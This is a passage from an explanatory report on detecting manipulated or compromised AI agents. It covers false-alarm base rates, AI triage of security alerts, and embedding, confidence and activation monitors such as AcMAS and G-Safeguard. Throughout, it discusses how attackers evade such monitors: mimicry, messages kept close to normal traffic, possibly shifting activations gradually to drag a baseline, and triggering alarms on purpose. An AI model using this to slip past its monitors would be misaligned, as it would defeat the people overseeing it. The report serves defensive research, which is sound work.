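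Nakibly and Babo's search shows how far this kind of narrowing can go. Each step below removed items that were unlikely to contain an attack:

| Items remaining | Number | Attacks among them |
|---|---|---|
| Everything scanned | 142.7 million | 1 in 3.3 million |
| Items with hidden text | 4.9 million | 1 in 114,000 |
| Flagged by a fast language model | 34,448 | 1 in 800 |
| Kept by a stronger language model | 13,141 | 1 in 306 |
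| Left after removing text copied from projects' own templates | 5,251 | 1 in 122 |

The first step raised the base rate 29-fold without a language model, running on a laptop at about 4,300 items a second. It worked because the researchers expected a specific behavior from attackers, which was hiding instructions from human readers.

Even after this narrowing, most alarms were false. The stronger model labelled 1,019 of the remaining items as attacks, but human reviewers confirmed only 32 of them, or 3%. The model also put 11 real attacks in a milder category. Of the false alarms, 101 were messages that projects had written to coordinate their own agents, in commanding language that resembled an attack. A monitor of messages between agents would have to leave this kind of traffic alone, and it grew fivefold in four months.

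Risky actions may also raise more false alarms than ordinary messages, because payments and deletions are unusual and a monitor with a baseline built from all traffic would tend to flag them. If the false-positive rate among the 1,000 risky messages were 5%, precision would fall from 42% to 13%. A separate baseline for risky actions would help, but it would be built from one-hundredth as many examples.

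A second detector raises the precision further if it makes different mistakes from the first. In the odds form of Bayes' theorem, each independent detector multiplies the odds by its d ÷ f, which is 17 for the StepShield judge. If that judge checked the thousand or so messages flagged at the 1% false-positive rate, the precision would rise from 0.9% to about 13%. But two detectors often flag the same harmless message. A baseline and a judge might both flag a supplier's urgent request to change its bank account before a holiday, and the second alarm would then add very little to the first.

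## What false alarms cost the people and agents who act on them

Security analysts have long worked with alarms that are mostly false, so their experience is a good guide to what happens after a monitor raises one. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 at seven security operations centres. The title comes from a lead analyst, who estimated that "99% of the alarms we generate are false positives" and added that the team still had to look at them. One survey respondent reported one real threat in every 100 alerts, but another reported 50 in 200.

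### Correct alarms about harmless events

In most of these alarms, the detector found exactly what it was looking for, but the event had an innocent explanation. One interviewee called these benign triggers, and the interviewees distinguished them from false alarms, which have no security event behind them. For example, one customer sold a product called a "drop table". The same words form a database command that attackers use to delete data, so every sale set off an alarm. The analysts couldn't switch the rule off, because a real attack would contain the same words. Another analyst had been misled when a customer's network went quiet on Fridays, when its staff didn't work.

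A baseline is likely to produce many benign triggers, since it flags whatever is unusual. The 260-word invoice summary was one, because it really was far longer than normal. Knowing that the supplier had sent an unusually long invoice would have prevented that alarm, but a more accurate word count would not have.

In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (2024), Yang, Chen and colleagues measured how common false alarms are at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, where a security team of nine watches a network with more than 17,000 users. Between December 2020 and July 2022, one monitoring tool there raised 14.4 million alerts, about 25,000 a day.

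| Cause of the alert | Share of alerts |
|---|---|
| Successful attack | 0.01% |
| Failed attack | 27% |
| Benign trigger | 49% |
| Unknown | 24% |

The tool's precision is at least 27% if alarms about failed attacks count as correct, and about 0.01% if they don't. Even the lower figure comes mostly from a single break-in, which caused 1,101 of the 1,114 alerts about successful attacks.

The benign triggers included 2.7 million alerts about security testers working with the centre and 2.6 million notices that logging had failed. Sorting them out took extensive manual work with two of the centre's analysts, partly because many of the causes were undocumented. The most persistent "attacker", active on 573 days, was a scanner that a member of the security team had set up to test the blocking system. The tool used written rules rather than a learned baseline, so the shares might differ for an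 anomaly detector. But a company's agents probably generate just as many undocumented tests and exceptions.

### What a review takes

The Illinois centre blocked the source of some alerts automatically, but about 13,800 alerts a day remained. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) gives a rough idea of how long it takes to check them. University volunteers played junior analysts and judged 50 alarms about accounts that had logged in from two distant cities impossibly quickly. The group for whom half the alarms were false took about 16 seconds per alarm, and the group for whom 86% were false took about 21. At 21 seconds each, the centre's remaining alerts would take about 80 hours a day to check, which is the work of about ten people on eight-hour shifts.

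In the group with more false alarms, only 33% of the alarms that the typical member passed on to a senior analyst were real, compared with 80% in the other group. Most of this gap arose because the group with more false alarms had only seven real attacks to find, while the other had 25. Even if its members had judged each alarm as well as the other group did, the figure would have been only about 40%. The typical member of either group caught roughly 85% of the attacks, and both groups made the right decision about three quarters of the time.

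The experiment therefore gives little support to the common claim that false alarms dull people's judgement. However, it lasted less than an hour, and the analysts Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed described losing trust in unexplained alarms over much longer periods. Some also passed doubtful alarms on to customers for fear of fines or of looking incompetent, which shifts the burden to the customers. Alarms are harder to check when analysts don't know what has changed on the network. One team wasted effort on a surge of unusual traffic that came from a new security tool nobody had told them about.

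Review also takes time that an attacker can use. In November 2021, an attacker got into one of the Illinois centre's servers at 3:42 in the morning. The first alert came two minutes later, when the server began scanning outside machines, but an analyst didn't cut it off until 7:11. By then it had tried more than 1,000 times to log in to other systems. An AI agent with access to payments could do a lot of damage in three and a half hours, so human review protects the company only if the system holds the suspicious action until the review is done.

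### Waiting for another alarm

A monitor can also wait for more evidence before acting. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* (2008) models this choice for a detector that watches a computer system's users, few of whom are hackers. Most signals are false, so acting on every one wastes effort, but ignoring them all makes the detector useless. The paper derives the best length of time to wait before acting on a signal, as well as a simpler, short-sighted policy, because the best one is hard to apply in practice. In simulations, the simpler policy did better than several common alternatives, including acting after a fixed number of signals.

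The odds formula shows why waiting can help. Suppose one agent in 10,000 is compromised and, as in the earlier example, each alarm multiplies the odds of manipulation by 90. If the alarms are independent, then:

odds after k alarms = odds before × 90ᵏ

The probability that the agent is compromised is 0.9% after one alarm, 45% after two and 99% after three. In practice it would rise more slowly, because false alarms tend to cluster.

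Some monitors for agents already work roughly like this. *INFA-Guard* (2026) describes a detector that estimates the probability that other agents have corrupted an agent, then smooths the estimate over time with a factor of 0.3. This usually means that the newest estimate gets a weight of 0.3 and the previous smoothed value gets 0.7. If an agent's estimate jumped from 0.1 to 0.9 and stayed there, its smoothed value would rise to 0.34 after one round and 0.63 after three. The detector also clears an agent if it is far from any known attacker, no other suspects are nearby and its estimate is barely rising.

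Waiting for more messages before acting helps against attacks that need many messages, such as one that spreads from agent to agent, but not against a forged invoice, which needs only one message to get paid.

### Isolating an agent at once

In 2013 attackers installed malware on the retailer Target's network to steal customers' card details. Target's detector raised an alarm, which a team in Bangalore passed on to colleagues in Minneapolis, who took no action. The detector could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's staff had turned that function off. Alahmadi and colleagues say this is not unusual, because most security centres don't trust their alarms enough to let them interrupt business.

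If a system blocks work as soon as an alarm goes off, every false alarm results in lost work. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) defines its false-positive rate accordingly, as the share of harmless runs that the system does not allow to proceed. With current detectors, the losses could be large. The language-model inspector in *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) caught about five attacks in six but flagged one harmless message in nine. The paper recommends sending the inspector's alerts to a coordinating agent and using a separate check of behaviour, which ignores content, only to inform decisions.

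About 39% of the alerts that the Illinois centre handled by automatic blocking were benign triggers. Many involved outside security testers, and blocking a tester probably does little harm. Blocking an agent that others depend on could do much more. *DART* (2026) permanently removes an agent once the anomaly rate of its recent work reaches 65%. In a simulation, this removed all three malicious agents and no harmless ones. But two of the malicious agents corrupted 60% and 100% of their work, so the test provides little evidence about how the rule would treat harmless agents that behave oddly for a while.

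Whether to isolate an agent depends on the two possible losses. Let p be the precision, L the loss if the company ignores a real attack, and C the cost of isolating a harmless agent. Isolation has the lower expected loss if:

p × L > (1 − p) × C, or equivalently p > C ÷ (C + L)

Suppose a successful fraud costs the invoice company €20,000, and wrongly isolating the paying agent costs €500 in staff time and late payments. Isolating the agent is better than doing nothing if more than 2.4% of alarms are correct. If isolation stopped all payments for a day and cost €5,000, more than 20% of alarms would have to be correct.

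The company could also hold the message while a person checks it, at a cost of €10 per alarm. Suppose the reviewer recognises 85% of attacks and wrongly isolates the agent after 25% of false alarms, roughly in line with the experiment. With C at €500, the expected losses for three of the precision levels calculated earlier are:

| Precision | Do nothing | Isolate at once | Hold and review |
|---|---|---|---|
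| 0.9% | €180 | €496 | €161 |
| 8% | €1,600 | €460 | €365 |
| 47% | €9,400 | €265 | €1,486 |

*Expected loss per alarm*

At the lowest precision, reviewing alarms is hardly better than ignoring them, because the reviewer's wrong isolations cancel most of the benefit. Review is clearly worthwhile at 8% precision. At 47%, immediate isolation is much better than review, because there are many real attacks and a reviewer would let 15% of them through. A better reviewer would make review worthwhile over a wider range of precision, as would a milder response, such as asking the sender to write the message again.

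The calculation leaves out the harm from attackers who set off alarms on purpose. If they know that an alarm automatically isolates an agent, they can shut down the company's payments this way without stealing any money.

### Letting AI sort the alarms

Language models could make reviewing alarms much cheaper and faster, which would address many of the complaints about false alarms. Solomon and colleagues added a language-model review step to LumiMAS, their monitor for groups of agents. The model reads the log of each flagged run and either names the type of failure or labels the run benign, which cancels the alarm. This lowered the false-positive rate by about 60% on average.

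Their combined detector, which uses both text and measures such as timing, wrongly flagged 27% of harmless runs on average, so cutting these false alarms by 60% would leave about 11%. If one run in 100 were an attack and the second step never cancelled a correct alarm, precision would rise from about 3% to 7%. Reviewers would have far fewer false alarms to check, but most alarms would still be false.

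The language model also tended to label deliberate attacks as hallucinations, in which a model makes something up by mistake. The alarm still goes off, but the label could send it to the wrong people. An engineer who thinks an agent has hallucinated might rerun it or reword its instructions and leave the attacker's text in the database.

Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, measured how often AI dismisses alerts about real attacks. They replayed four days of recorded activity on a company network, including an attack, and gave the resulting 1,247 alerts to GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. The model could search the surrounding logs before it dismissed each alert or passed it to an analyst. They tried five common ways of organising the work, from one quick pass to several investigations and a majority vote. The quick pass did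 best but still dismissed 40% of the 225 alerts the attack caused. The worst approach dismissed 70%.

Many of the mistakes followed searches that found nothing. In one approach, the model dismissed 99% of the attack alerts when none of its searches returned any records, compared with 30% when at least one did. An empty result may only mean that the model looked in the wrong place. Having the model review its own decisions made the results worse. In one version, the review corrected 16 decisions but spoiled 79 that had been right.

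Tsegai and colleagues then divided the work among four agents running on the same model. One plans the investigation and proposes a verdict, another runs the searches, and a third looks for objections without seeing the first agent's reasoning. The fourth decides or asks for more evidence, and it may dismiss an alert only if there is positive evidence that the event was harmless or the investigation has been thorough. This system dismissed only 3% of the attack alerts and passed about 12 of the 1,022 harmless ones on for review. At that rate, the Illinois centre's analysts would have about 160 harmless alerts a day to check instead of nearly 14,000.

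However, the test was easier than it appears from these figures. Two detection rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones in the sample. Passing on every alert from those two rules and no others would have caught 98% of the attack alerts with no false alarms. The results are good evidence that how an investigation is organised matters, but weaker evidence that the new system can tell attacks from harmless events that look the same.

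Newer models make fewer mistakes. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 correctly classified 98 of 100 alerts and Claude 4.5 Sonnet correctly classified 96. Half of the 100 alerts were real attacks. In a second set, each model missed one of only five attacks, so the true miss rate could be from under 1% to about 70%. Both models date from 2025, and current ones would probably do better. But these alerts came from network traffic, whereas a model sorting alarms about agents would have to read messages that somebody may have written to mislead it.

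The software company Elastic uses AI triage in its own security operations centre. At first, the AI's verdicts matched the analysts' about 60% of the time, and the analysts stopped reading its summaries. Elastic then gave the AI written instructions for each detection rule, personnel data (such as who was about to leave the company) and the analysts' verdicts on similar cases from the past 30 days. Agreement rose to 92% with the same model. This fits what analysts say about needing knowledge of the company to recognise benign triggers.

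Agreement with analysts is a poor measure of missed attacks, though. Elastic gives the example of a rule that has fired 50 times, 48 of them false positives. An AI that dismissed all 50 alerts would agree with the analysts 96% of the time and miss both attacks. Analysts can also now accept the AI's verdict and close a case with one click, so they may agree more readily than if they had investigated the case themselves.

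AI may be more useful as an assistant to analysts. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025) compared analysts with and without one company's AI product in simulated investigations. Those with the product finished 45–61% faster and were 22–29% more accurate.

The financial case for AI triage, however, depends largely on removing human supervision. In *From Hype to ROI*, Casoria, Araldo and colleagues (2026) simulated the costs and savings of language models in security operations centres, including the time analysts spend checking the output and redoing bad work. Most set-ups lost money. With the most accurate models, a centre could justify investing about 10% of its running costs. This rose to 80–90% if the AI worked unsupervised, but only to 20% if redoing bad work cost nothing. But the researchers assumed that the finished work was as good as a human analyst's, so the savings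 from unsupervised triage don't account for any extra attacks that the AI dismisses.

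## Whether manipulation can look like normal traffic

Faster review helps only with attacks that raise an alarm. The forged invoice passed the word-count check by luck. How easily an attacker could evade the detector deliberately depends on how much harmful behaviour it already treats as normal.

### Where accepted and harmful behaviour overlap

Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, described mimicry with two sets. Set A contains every sequence of actions that the detector accepts without an alarm. Set M contains every sequence that achieves the attacker's goal. A mimicry attack is possible exactly when at least one sequence belongs to both:

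A ∩ M ≠ ∅

Manipulation includes every variation on an attack that has the same effect, so a detector that catches the usual version may still accept another. A good score against known attacks therefore doesn't rule out manipulative messages that the detector would accept as normal.

In the invoice system, M consists of all the messages that would get the fraudster paid. A detector that only counts words accepts nearly all of them, but one that also compares the bank account with the supplier's past accounts accepts very few, unless the fraudster's account is already in the records.

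A company can reduce the overlap by shrinking either A or M. A stricter detector shrinks A but usually raises more false alarms. Permissions, such as the register of approved accounts, shrink M because fewer messages can then get the fraudster paid. This is one reason to expect mimicry to work less well against rules than against detectors.

Wagner and Soto tried their framework on pH, a successor to Forrest and colleagues' system-call monitor. They began with a publicly available attack that pH detected. No sequence containing all the original steps could get past pH, but they found a different sequence with a similarly harmful effect. It would produce no mismatches with the baseline, so no threshold would have caught it.

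They tested one attack on one program with one detector, and compared the sequence with the stored baseline rather than running it on a protected machine. They considered this enough to show that the risk existed, but not how large it was.

They also assumed that attackers know how the detector works and roughly what its baseline contains. That is plausible for standard software, which behaves much the same on every computer. Traffic between agents varies more from company to company, and an outsider who can only send invoices never sees it. But someone who has taken over one agent can read the messages it receives and imitate them.

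Wagner and Soto advised designers to record more about each action and to keep the set of accepted behaviour as small and precise as possible. In *What Happened to Anomaly Detection?*, Inoue and Somayaji (2006) objected that this makes other problems worse, because every extra feature multiplies the number of combinations a detector can distinguish. If the invoice company sorts messages into 10 lengths, 200 suppliers and 300 accounts, there are 600,000 combinations, and each legitimate one missing from the training data will trigger a false alarm when it appears. Among the published detectors Inoue and Somayaji compared, false-positive rates seemed to rise roughly with the number of combinations.

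Inoue and Somayaji thought the field worried too much about mimicry. Of the attacks in the 1996 tests by Forrest and colleagues, only one was reasonably open to mimicry. Most of the others relied on programming errors and dangerous features already in the program, which gives an attacker fewer ways to disguise them. A 2003 detector that examined the details of each system call could also catch Wagner and Soto's example. Inoue and Somayaji recommended combining several simple baselines for coverage, each tuned to raise few false alarms.

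That recommendation suits agents well, since a company can keep separate baselines for accounts, message routes and tool calls. The reassurance about mimicry is less convincing here, because someone writing to an agent chooses every word, and there are far more ways to phrase a request than to open a file.

### The limit set by overlapping traffic

A second approach is to work out the largest share of attacks that any detector could catch. If the same messages can occur in both normal and manipulated traffic, even the best possible detector will make mistakes, and how many it makes depends on how much the two kinds of traffic overlap.

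The total variation distance measures this. Let P(x) be the probability that a normal message looks like x to the monitor, and Q(x) the probability that a manipulated one does. Then:

TV = ½ × the sum over all x of |P(x) − Q(x)|

The distance is 0 if the two kinds of traffic look identical and 1 if no message could belong to both. Tulsiani (2025), in *Information and Coding Theory*, a set of university lecture notes, proves that the false-positive rate and the miss rate of any test add up to at least 1 − TV. Since the miss rate is one minus the detection rate:

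detection rate ≤ false-positive rate + TV

Suppose a monitor sorts messages by length, and manipulated messages tend to be slightly longer:

| Length | Normal messages | Manipulated messages | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 60% | 55% | 5 points |
| Medium | 30% | 30% | 0 points |
| Long | 10% | 15% | 5 points |

A detector that flags every long message catches 15% of manipulated messages and wrongly flags 10% of normal ones, a gap of five points. The shares of long and short messages each differ by five points between the two groups, so the total variation distance is half of 10 points, or 0.05. No other detector based only on whether a message is long or short can have a wider gap between its detection rate and its false-positive rate.

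The company whose agents exchange 100,000 messages a day could not handle 10,000 false alarms a day. If it requires a false-positive rate of 0.1% and the distance is 0.05, no detector can catch more than 5.1% of the manipulated messages. With 10 manipulated messages a day, the company would catch at most about one every two days, while getting about 100 false alarms a day.

Even a detection rate of 5.1% is optimistic, because about one manipulated message in 20 would have to contain something that almost never occurs in normal traffic. Long messages are too common in normal traffic to meet that requirement. A detector that flagged a random 1% of long messages would have a false-positive rate of 0.1% and catch 0.15% of manipulated messages.

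*Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) applies the same mathematics to detectors of AI-written essays. Better algorithms can approach the limit but not exceed it. However, the limit depends on what the detector observes, so an operator can raise it by observing something else. For example, forged invoices are about as long as genuine ones but rarely name the same accounts. The limit is therefore a reason to choose carefully what the detector observes, and it does not prove that detection must fail.

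The figure of 0.05 is only an illustration. Estimating the real distance would take many examples of attacks, which few companies have. There is also more than one distance to estimate. Schnell points out that human and AI writing both come in many varieties, so a detector that separates one human-AI pair may fail on another. The problem is worse for agents because attackers control Q, and a careful attacker will choose messages that bring Q close to P.

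### Adding up evidence from many messages

Weak evidence from single messages can add up. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) shows that if two sources differ at all, the total variation (TV) distance between samples from them approaches 1 exponentially fast as the samples grow. According to *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026), reliable detection takes on the order of 1/TV² independent samples, or about 400 when the TV distance between single samples is 0.05.

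The number also depends on the kind of difference. The middle column of the table below assumes a rare giveaway, such as an odd phrase, that appears in 5.1% of a compromised agent's messages and 0.1% of a harmless agent's. The last column assumes the small difference in length from the earlier example. In both cases, the distance per message is 0.05, and the detector may wrongly flag at most one harmless agent in 1,000.

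| Messages from the agent | Caught by a rare giveaway | Caught by length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1% | 0.15% |
| 100 | 89% | about 7% |
| 400 | over 99% | about 55% |
| 1,000 | over 99% | about 97% |

If manipulation leaves odd phrases in an agent's messages, the detector can flag the agent once three appear in 100 messages. A signal that is nearly useless for judging a single message can therefore expose an agent that keeps misbehaving. This is the strongest theoretical argument for monitoring agents over time.

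This calculation assumes that every message from the compromised agent is manipulated. If only one in 100 is, the total variation distance (TV) per message falls from 0.05 to 0.0005, and 1/TV² rises from 400 to 4 million. An agent that sent 1,000 messages a day would take about 11 years to send 4 million messages.

The messages also have to be independent. Schnell notes that extra text can never make the best possible detector worse, but that its error may not shrink towards zero without further assumptions about how the sources differ. Agents in a group read and repeat each other's messages, so the same claim from ten agents may be only one piece of evidence.

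### Messages close to normal ones

Zhang, Zheng and Chen (2026), in *When Embedding-Based Defenses Fail*, studied mimicry against detectors that use embeddings. They proved a theorem about any detector whose score changes smoothly from one embedding to the next. In their notation a high score means normal, and the detector accepts any message that scores zero or more. Suppose every normal message scores at least γ, a safety margin, and moving one unit away in the space of embeddings changes the score by at most L. Then for a message at distance r from the nearest normal one:

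score ≥ γ − L × r

A detector that accepts every message scoring zero or higher can miss manipulation that stays close to normal traffic. If normal messages score at least γ and the score changes by at most L per unit of distance, the detector must accept any message within γ ÷ L of a normal one, whatever it contains. For example, if γ is 2 and L is 4, any message within half a unit of a normal one passes.

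Designers can't simply remove the margin, because the detector would then flag any harmless message that differed slightly from the training data. Zhang and colleagues argue that training on obvious attacks makes the problem worse. A loose boundary is enough to separate such attacks from normal messages, so the training doesn't push the detector toward a tighter one.

In Wagner and Soto's terms, the theorem proves that A, the set of messages the monitor accepts, includes those close to every normal message. It doesn't prove that any of these are also in M, the set of messages that achieve the attacker's goal, though sometimes they are, as the false bank account shows. The theorem doesn't apply to an exact check of the account number, because a single wrong digit changes the check's result.

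To find out how much harm compromised agents can do with messages that look normal, Zhang and colleagues ran groups of agents that discussed questions over several rounds while compromised members pushed a wrong answer. They compared an obvious attack, of the kind common in earlier studies, with three near-normal attacks, whose messages stayed close to those of the other agents. The main tests of the detection signal used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024, on multiple-choice questions.

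In the obvious attack, the average distance between an attacker's message and a harmless one was 0.236, compared with 0.198 between harmless messages that supported different answers. In the near-normal attacks, the attacker's distance ranged from 0.156 to 0.205, and the distance between harmless agents who disagreed ranged from 0.152 to 0.239. The manipulation was therefore about as unusual as disagreement between harmless agents, and a detector strict enough to flag it would often flag that disagreement too.

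In the first round, the embedding signal scored 0.94 for the obvious attack and averaged 0.60 for the near-normal attacks, apparently on the AUROC scale. When nobody blocked any messages, the average for the near-normal attacks fell to 0.52 in the second round and 0.50 in the third, by which point the embeddings no longer helped to find the attacker.

Detection got harder as messages accumulated, because harmless agents began to repeat the attacker's claims and their messages grew more like the attacker's. This happened faster in networks with more connections. When every agent could message every other, detection fell below the researchers' cut-off in the first round and 48% of attacks succeeded. In the sparsest random network, detection stayed above the cut-off until the third round and 16% succeeded. These results favour the simple chains most companies use, and they mean a monitor should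 act early, before it has seen much traffic.

### What the disguise costs the attacker

Attackers can do less damage when they stay close to normal behaviour. Without a defence, the obvious attack cut the group's accuracy from 65% to 21%, while the near-normal attacks cut it to between 37% and 40%. The disguise reduced the damage by at least a third. A detector can therefore reduce damage by forcing attackers to behave more normally, even if it never raises an alarm.

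But the advantage mostly disappears once attackers face a detector. Zhang and colleagues tested G-Safeguard and GUARDIAN, a detector that learns to reconstruct normal activity. The last row shows their own defence, described below, which uses the model's confidence.

| Defence | No attack | Obvious attack | Near-normal attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 21% | 37–40% |
| G-Safeguard | 68% | 42% | 30–44% |
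| GUARDIAN | 67% | 34% | 30–35% |
| Confidence | 68% | 62% | 47–63% |

*Share of questions the group answered correctly*

With G-Safeguard running, the group did worse under the most damaging near-normal attack than under the obvious one. In all three near-normal attacks, the group did worse with GUARDIAN than with no defence, probably because GUARDIAN sometimes cut off harmless agents and left the attacker in place.

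The failure wasn't universal. On school mathematics problems with Qwen3-4B, another small open model, the near-normal attacks lowered accuracy from 91% to 81%, and G-Safeguard raised it back to 89%. Larger and more recent models might also be harder to mislead. The tests did not include XG-Guard or SAIGuard, and SAIGuard might do better because it estimates a message's effect on the whole group.

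How much disguise weakens an attack also depends on the attacker's goal. An attacker in a debate has to persuade several agents, and a forceful argument probably works better than a mild one. The invoice fraudster doesn't need to persuade anyone, and the forged invoice works best when it looks completely ordinary, so mimicking normal traffic doesn't weaken the attack.

### Signals from inside the model

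Another reply is to look beyond the text. When a language model writes, it assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Zhang and colleagues measure its uncertainty at each step by the entropy of these probabilities:

entropy = − the sum over all tokens of p × log p

The method assumes that a model tends to be less certain when it defends a wrong answer. It measures uncertainty as the entropy of the model's token probabilities, which is 1 bit if two tokens are equally likely and 0.08 bits if one has a probability of 99% and the other 1%. It averages the highest entropies in a message, and a higher average means lower confidence. The system then either withholds messages with low confidence or attaches the confidence to each message and tells the recipient to give less weight to uncertain ones.

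Confidence was much better than embeddings at picking out near-normal attackers, especially when the system withheld doubtful messages from the start:

| Round | Embeddings | Embeddings, with blocking | Confidence | Confidence, with blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.75 |

Across the three near-normal attacks, the group answered an average of 53% of questions correctly with this defence and 39% without one, so the defence recovered about half of the lost accuracy. However, the attackers were only trying to keep their messages' embeddings close to those of normal messages. Zhang and colleagues did not test an attacker who also tried to appear confident.

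A deeper look uses activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Go Rogue*, built a detector called AcMAS that keeps a baseline of them. It takes the activations from the model's last layer at the end of each reply, scales them to a standard length and averages them over normal runs. It then scores new replies by their direction:

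anomaly score = 1 − cosine similarity to the normal average

Cosine similarity is close to 1 when two lists of numbers point in nearly the same direction. Xu and colleagues flag a reply if its score exceeds 0.12.

The tests of AcMAS covered prompt injections written to resemble ordinary queries, misleading tool results and false memories. Some groups of agents worked in fixed rounds. In others, each agent started whenever its next task was ready, which disrupts detectors that expect rounds. The table gives ranges over five sets of tasks. F1 combines precision and detection rate into one score, where 1 is perfect.

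| Detector | F1, fixed rounds | F1, no rounds | False-positive rate, fixed rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AcMAS | 0.93–0.95 | 0.92–0.94 | 4–6% |
| G-Safeguard | 0.69–0.74 | 0.41–0.46 | 20–26% |
| BlindGuard | 0.54–0.58 | 0.31–0.35 | 30–35% |

AcMAS's check takes about 3 milliseconds per reply. Instead of isolating a suspicious agent, AcMAS can also push its activations back towards the normal average and have it answer again. Groups finished 98% of their tasks with this correction, compared with 83% when G-Safeguard isolated the agents it flagged.

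These are the best results against disguised attacks so far, but a false-positive rate of 4% is still high when attacks are rare. If one reply in 10,000 were manipulated, only about one alarm in 400 would be correct. The test may also have been easier than it seems. In the published example of a false-memory attack, the compromised agents had standing instructions to convince the others and the harmless agents did not, so AcMAS may partly have detected the different instructions rather than the false information.

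In the invoice system, the agent that reads the forged invoice does its usual job under its usual instructions, and nothing in the model marks the account number as false. Its confidence and activations should therefore look normal. Internal signals can reveal an agent that is working against its group, but probably not one that is doing its job with convincing false information.

They also require access to the models. Measuring confidence requires token probabilities, which some commercial providers supply. Reading activations requires the model itself, so Xu and colleagues used open models, with a separate baseline for each. They argue that companies often keep their most sensitive work on such models anyway. But when two companies' agents communicate through A2A, neither company can inspect the other's model, and a confidence figure supplied by a compromised agent could not be trusted.

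Xu and colleagues leave open whether an attacker could evade AcMAS by shifting activations gradually, which might also move the baseline. Ordinary changes of work already cause false alarms. When they built the baseline from commonsense questions and then gave the agents tasks with tools, AcMAS flagged every harmless agent. Adding 100 normal examples of the new work to the original 100 made no difference. The false-positive rate fell to 16% after 200 new examples and 7% after 300. Xu and colleagues say that discarding the old baseline and starting again would take only 50 to 100 new examples, but an operator would first have to notice that the work had changed.

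## Whether a baseline can follow legitimate change without following an attacker

A company that notices a change in its agents' work can collect new examples and build a new baseline. It can also let the baseline update itself from recent traffic. Automatic updates save work, but they let anyone who can send traffic influence what counts as normal. How much this matters depends partly on how often legitimate traffic changes.

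### What changes without an attack

Changing a single setting can greatly alter an agent's behavior. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026) compared coding agents on 110 shared tasks. Raising the reasoning effort of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from medium to the highest level increased its tool actions from 24.2 to 43.4.

Changing an agent's model also changes its behaviour. In *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026), GPT-5.4 consulted its records of earlier work 0.14 times per task, while GPT-5.5 did so 6.41 times. Both made 13 or 14 other requests per task, so a baseline that counted only those would have missed the difference. A new model that takes over a long-running agent may also adopt patterns from its predecessor's history. *New Model, Old Habits* (2026) found that a small model used about four words per query in a shopping task and a larger one about eight.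 When the larger model inherited the smaller one's history, its queries shortened by nearly half the difference.

Operators don't always know that a model has changed. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) put the same questions to chatbots for 30 days. Halfway through, Mistral changed its chat interface, and the average length of its chatbot's comments on a presidential action rose from 31 to 90 characters. Every daily average after the change was higher than any before it. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports that an effect that was strong in GPT-4o in May 2026 was absent from all eight repeats in June, although the dated model name was the same. The paper attributes this to a silent update, but it is only one case.

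The tools that agents use also change. Many agents find and use tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic introduced in 2024. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, examined the public registry of MCP servers, the programs that offer these tools. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one published version, 51% had changed what they advertised. About 41% had made a silent change, such as rewriting a description while keeping the same identifiers. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) found that, of the tools in servers' first versions, 32.5% had been modified by the latest version and 22.1% had been withdrawn.

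Changes in the task itself tend to have a smaller, temporary effect. When the environment changed in *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents*, the average number of tool rounds per task rose from 10.7 to 12.7, then fell back to 11.2 by the fourth affected task.

Some researchers think agents also drift just by working together for a long time, but the best-known numbers come from simulation. In *Agent Drift*, Rath (2026) simulated 847 workflows and reported that drift became detectable after a median of 73 interactions and that task success fell from 87% to 51%. These results depend on what Rath assumed about agents' behaviour, so they show what such drift could look like but are no evidence of how common it is in real systems.

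Change can be dangerous even without an attacker. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes how safety rules can weaken as agents summarise and delegate work. For example, an instruction not to delete files outside one folder could turn into "clean up irrelevant files". An alarm about this drift would be useful even though nobody had manipulated the agents.

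### A control chart for the invoice company

A control chart uses the same rule as the word-count check on a series of readings over time, raising an alarm when a reading is too many standard deviations from the average of past ones. Walter Shewhart developed the control chart in the 1920s for factory production.

Suppose the invoice company records the average length of each day's messages. Over ten days, these daily averages have a mean of 120 words and a standard deviation of 8. The threshold is again 3 standard deviations, so the limits are 96 and 144 words. The company then takes on suppliers with longer invoices, and the daily averages rise to about 160 words and stay there. The table compares a fixed baseline with an adaptive one that uses the previous ten days.

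| Day with longer invoices | Fixed limits | Alarm at 160? | Adaptive limits | Alarm at 160? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96–144 | Yes | 96–144 | Yes |
| 2 | 96–144 | Yes | 79–169 | No |
| 6 | 96–144 | Yes | 72–208 | No |
| 11 | 96–144 | Yes | 136–184 | No |

The fixed baseline would keep raising false alarms on about 98% of days until somebody reset it. The adaptive baseline raises one alarm and then adjusts. Its limits are very wide around day 6 because the window contains both short and long messages, which increases the standard deviation. An attack that week would have to deviate much more than usual to raise an alarm.

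A short window also causes more false alarms, because a small number of readings gives a poor estimate of the standard deviation. If readings follow a bell curve and the limits are set at three standard deviations, about 0.3% of readings cause a false alarm when the baseline uses 200 past readings, but nearly 2% do when it uses ten.

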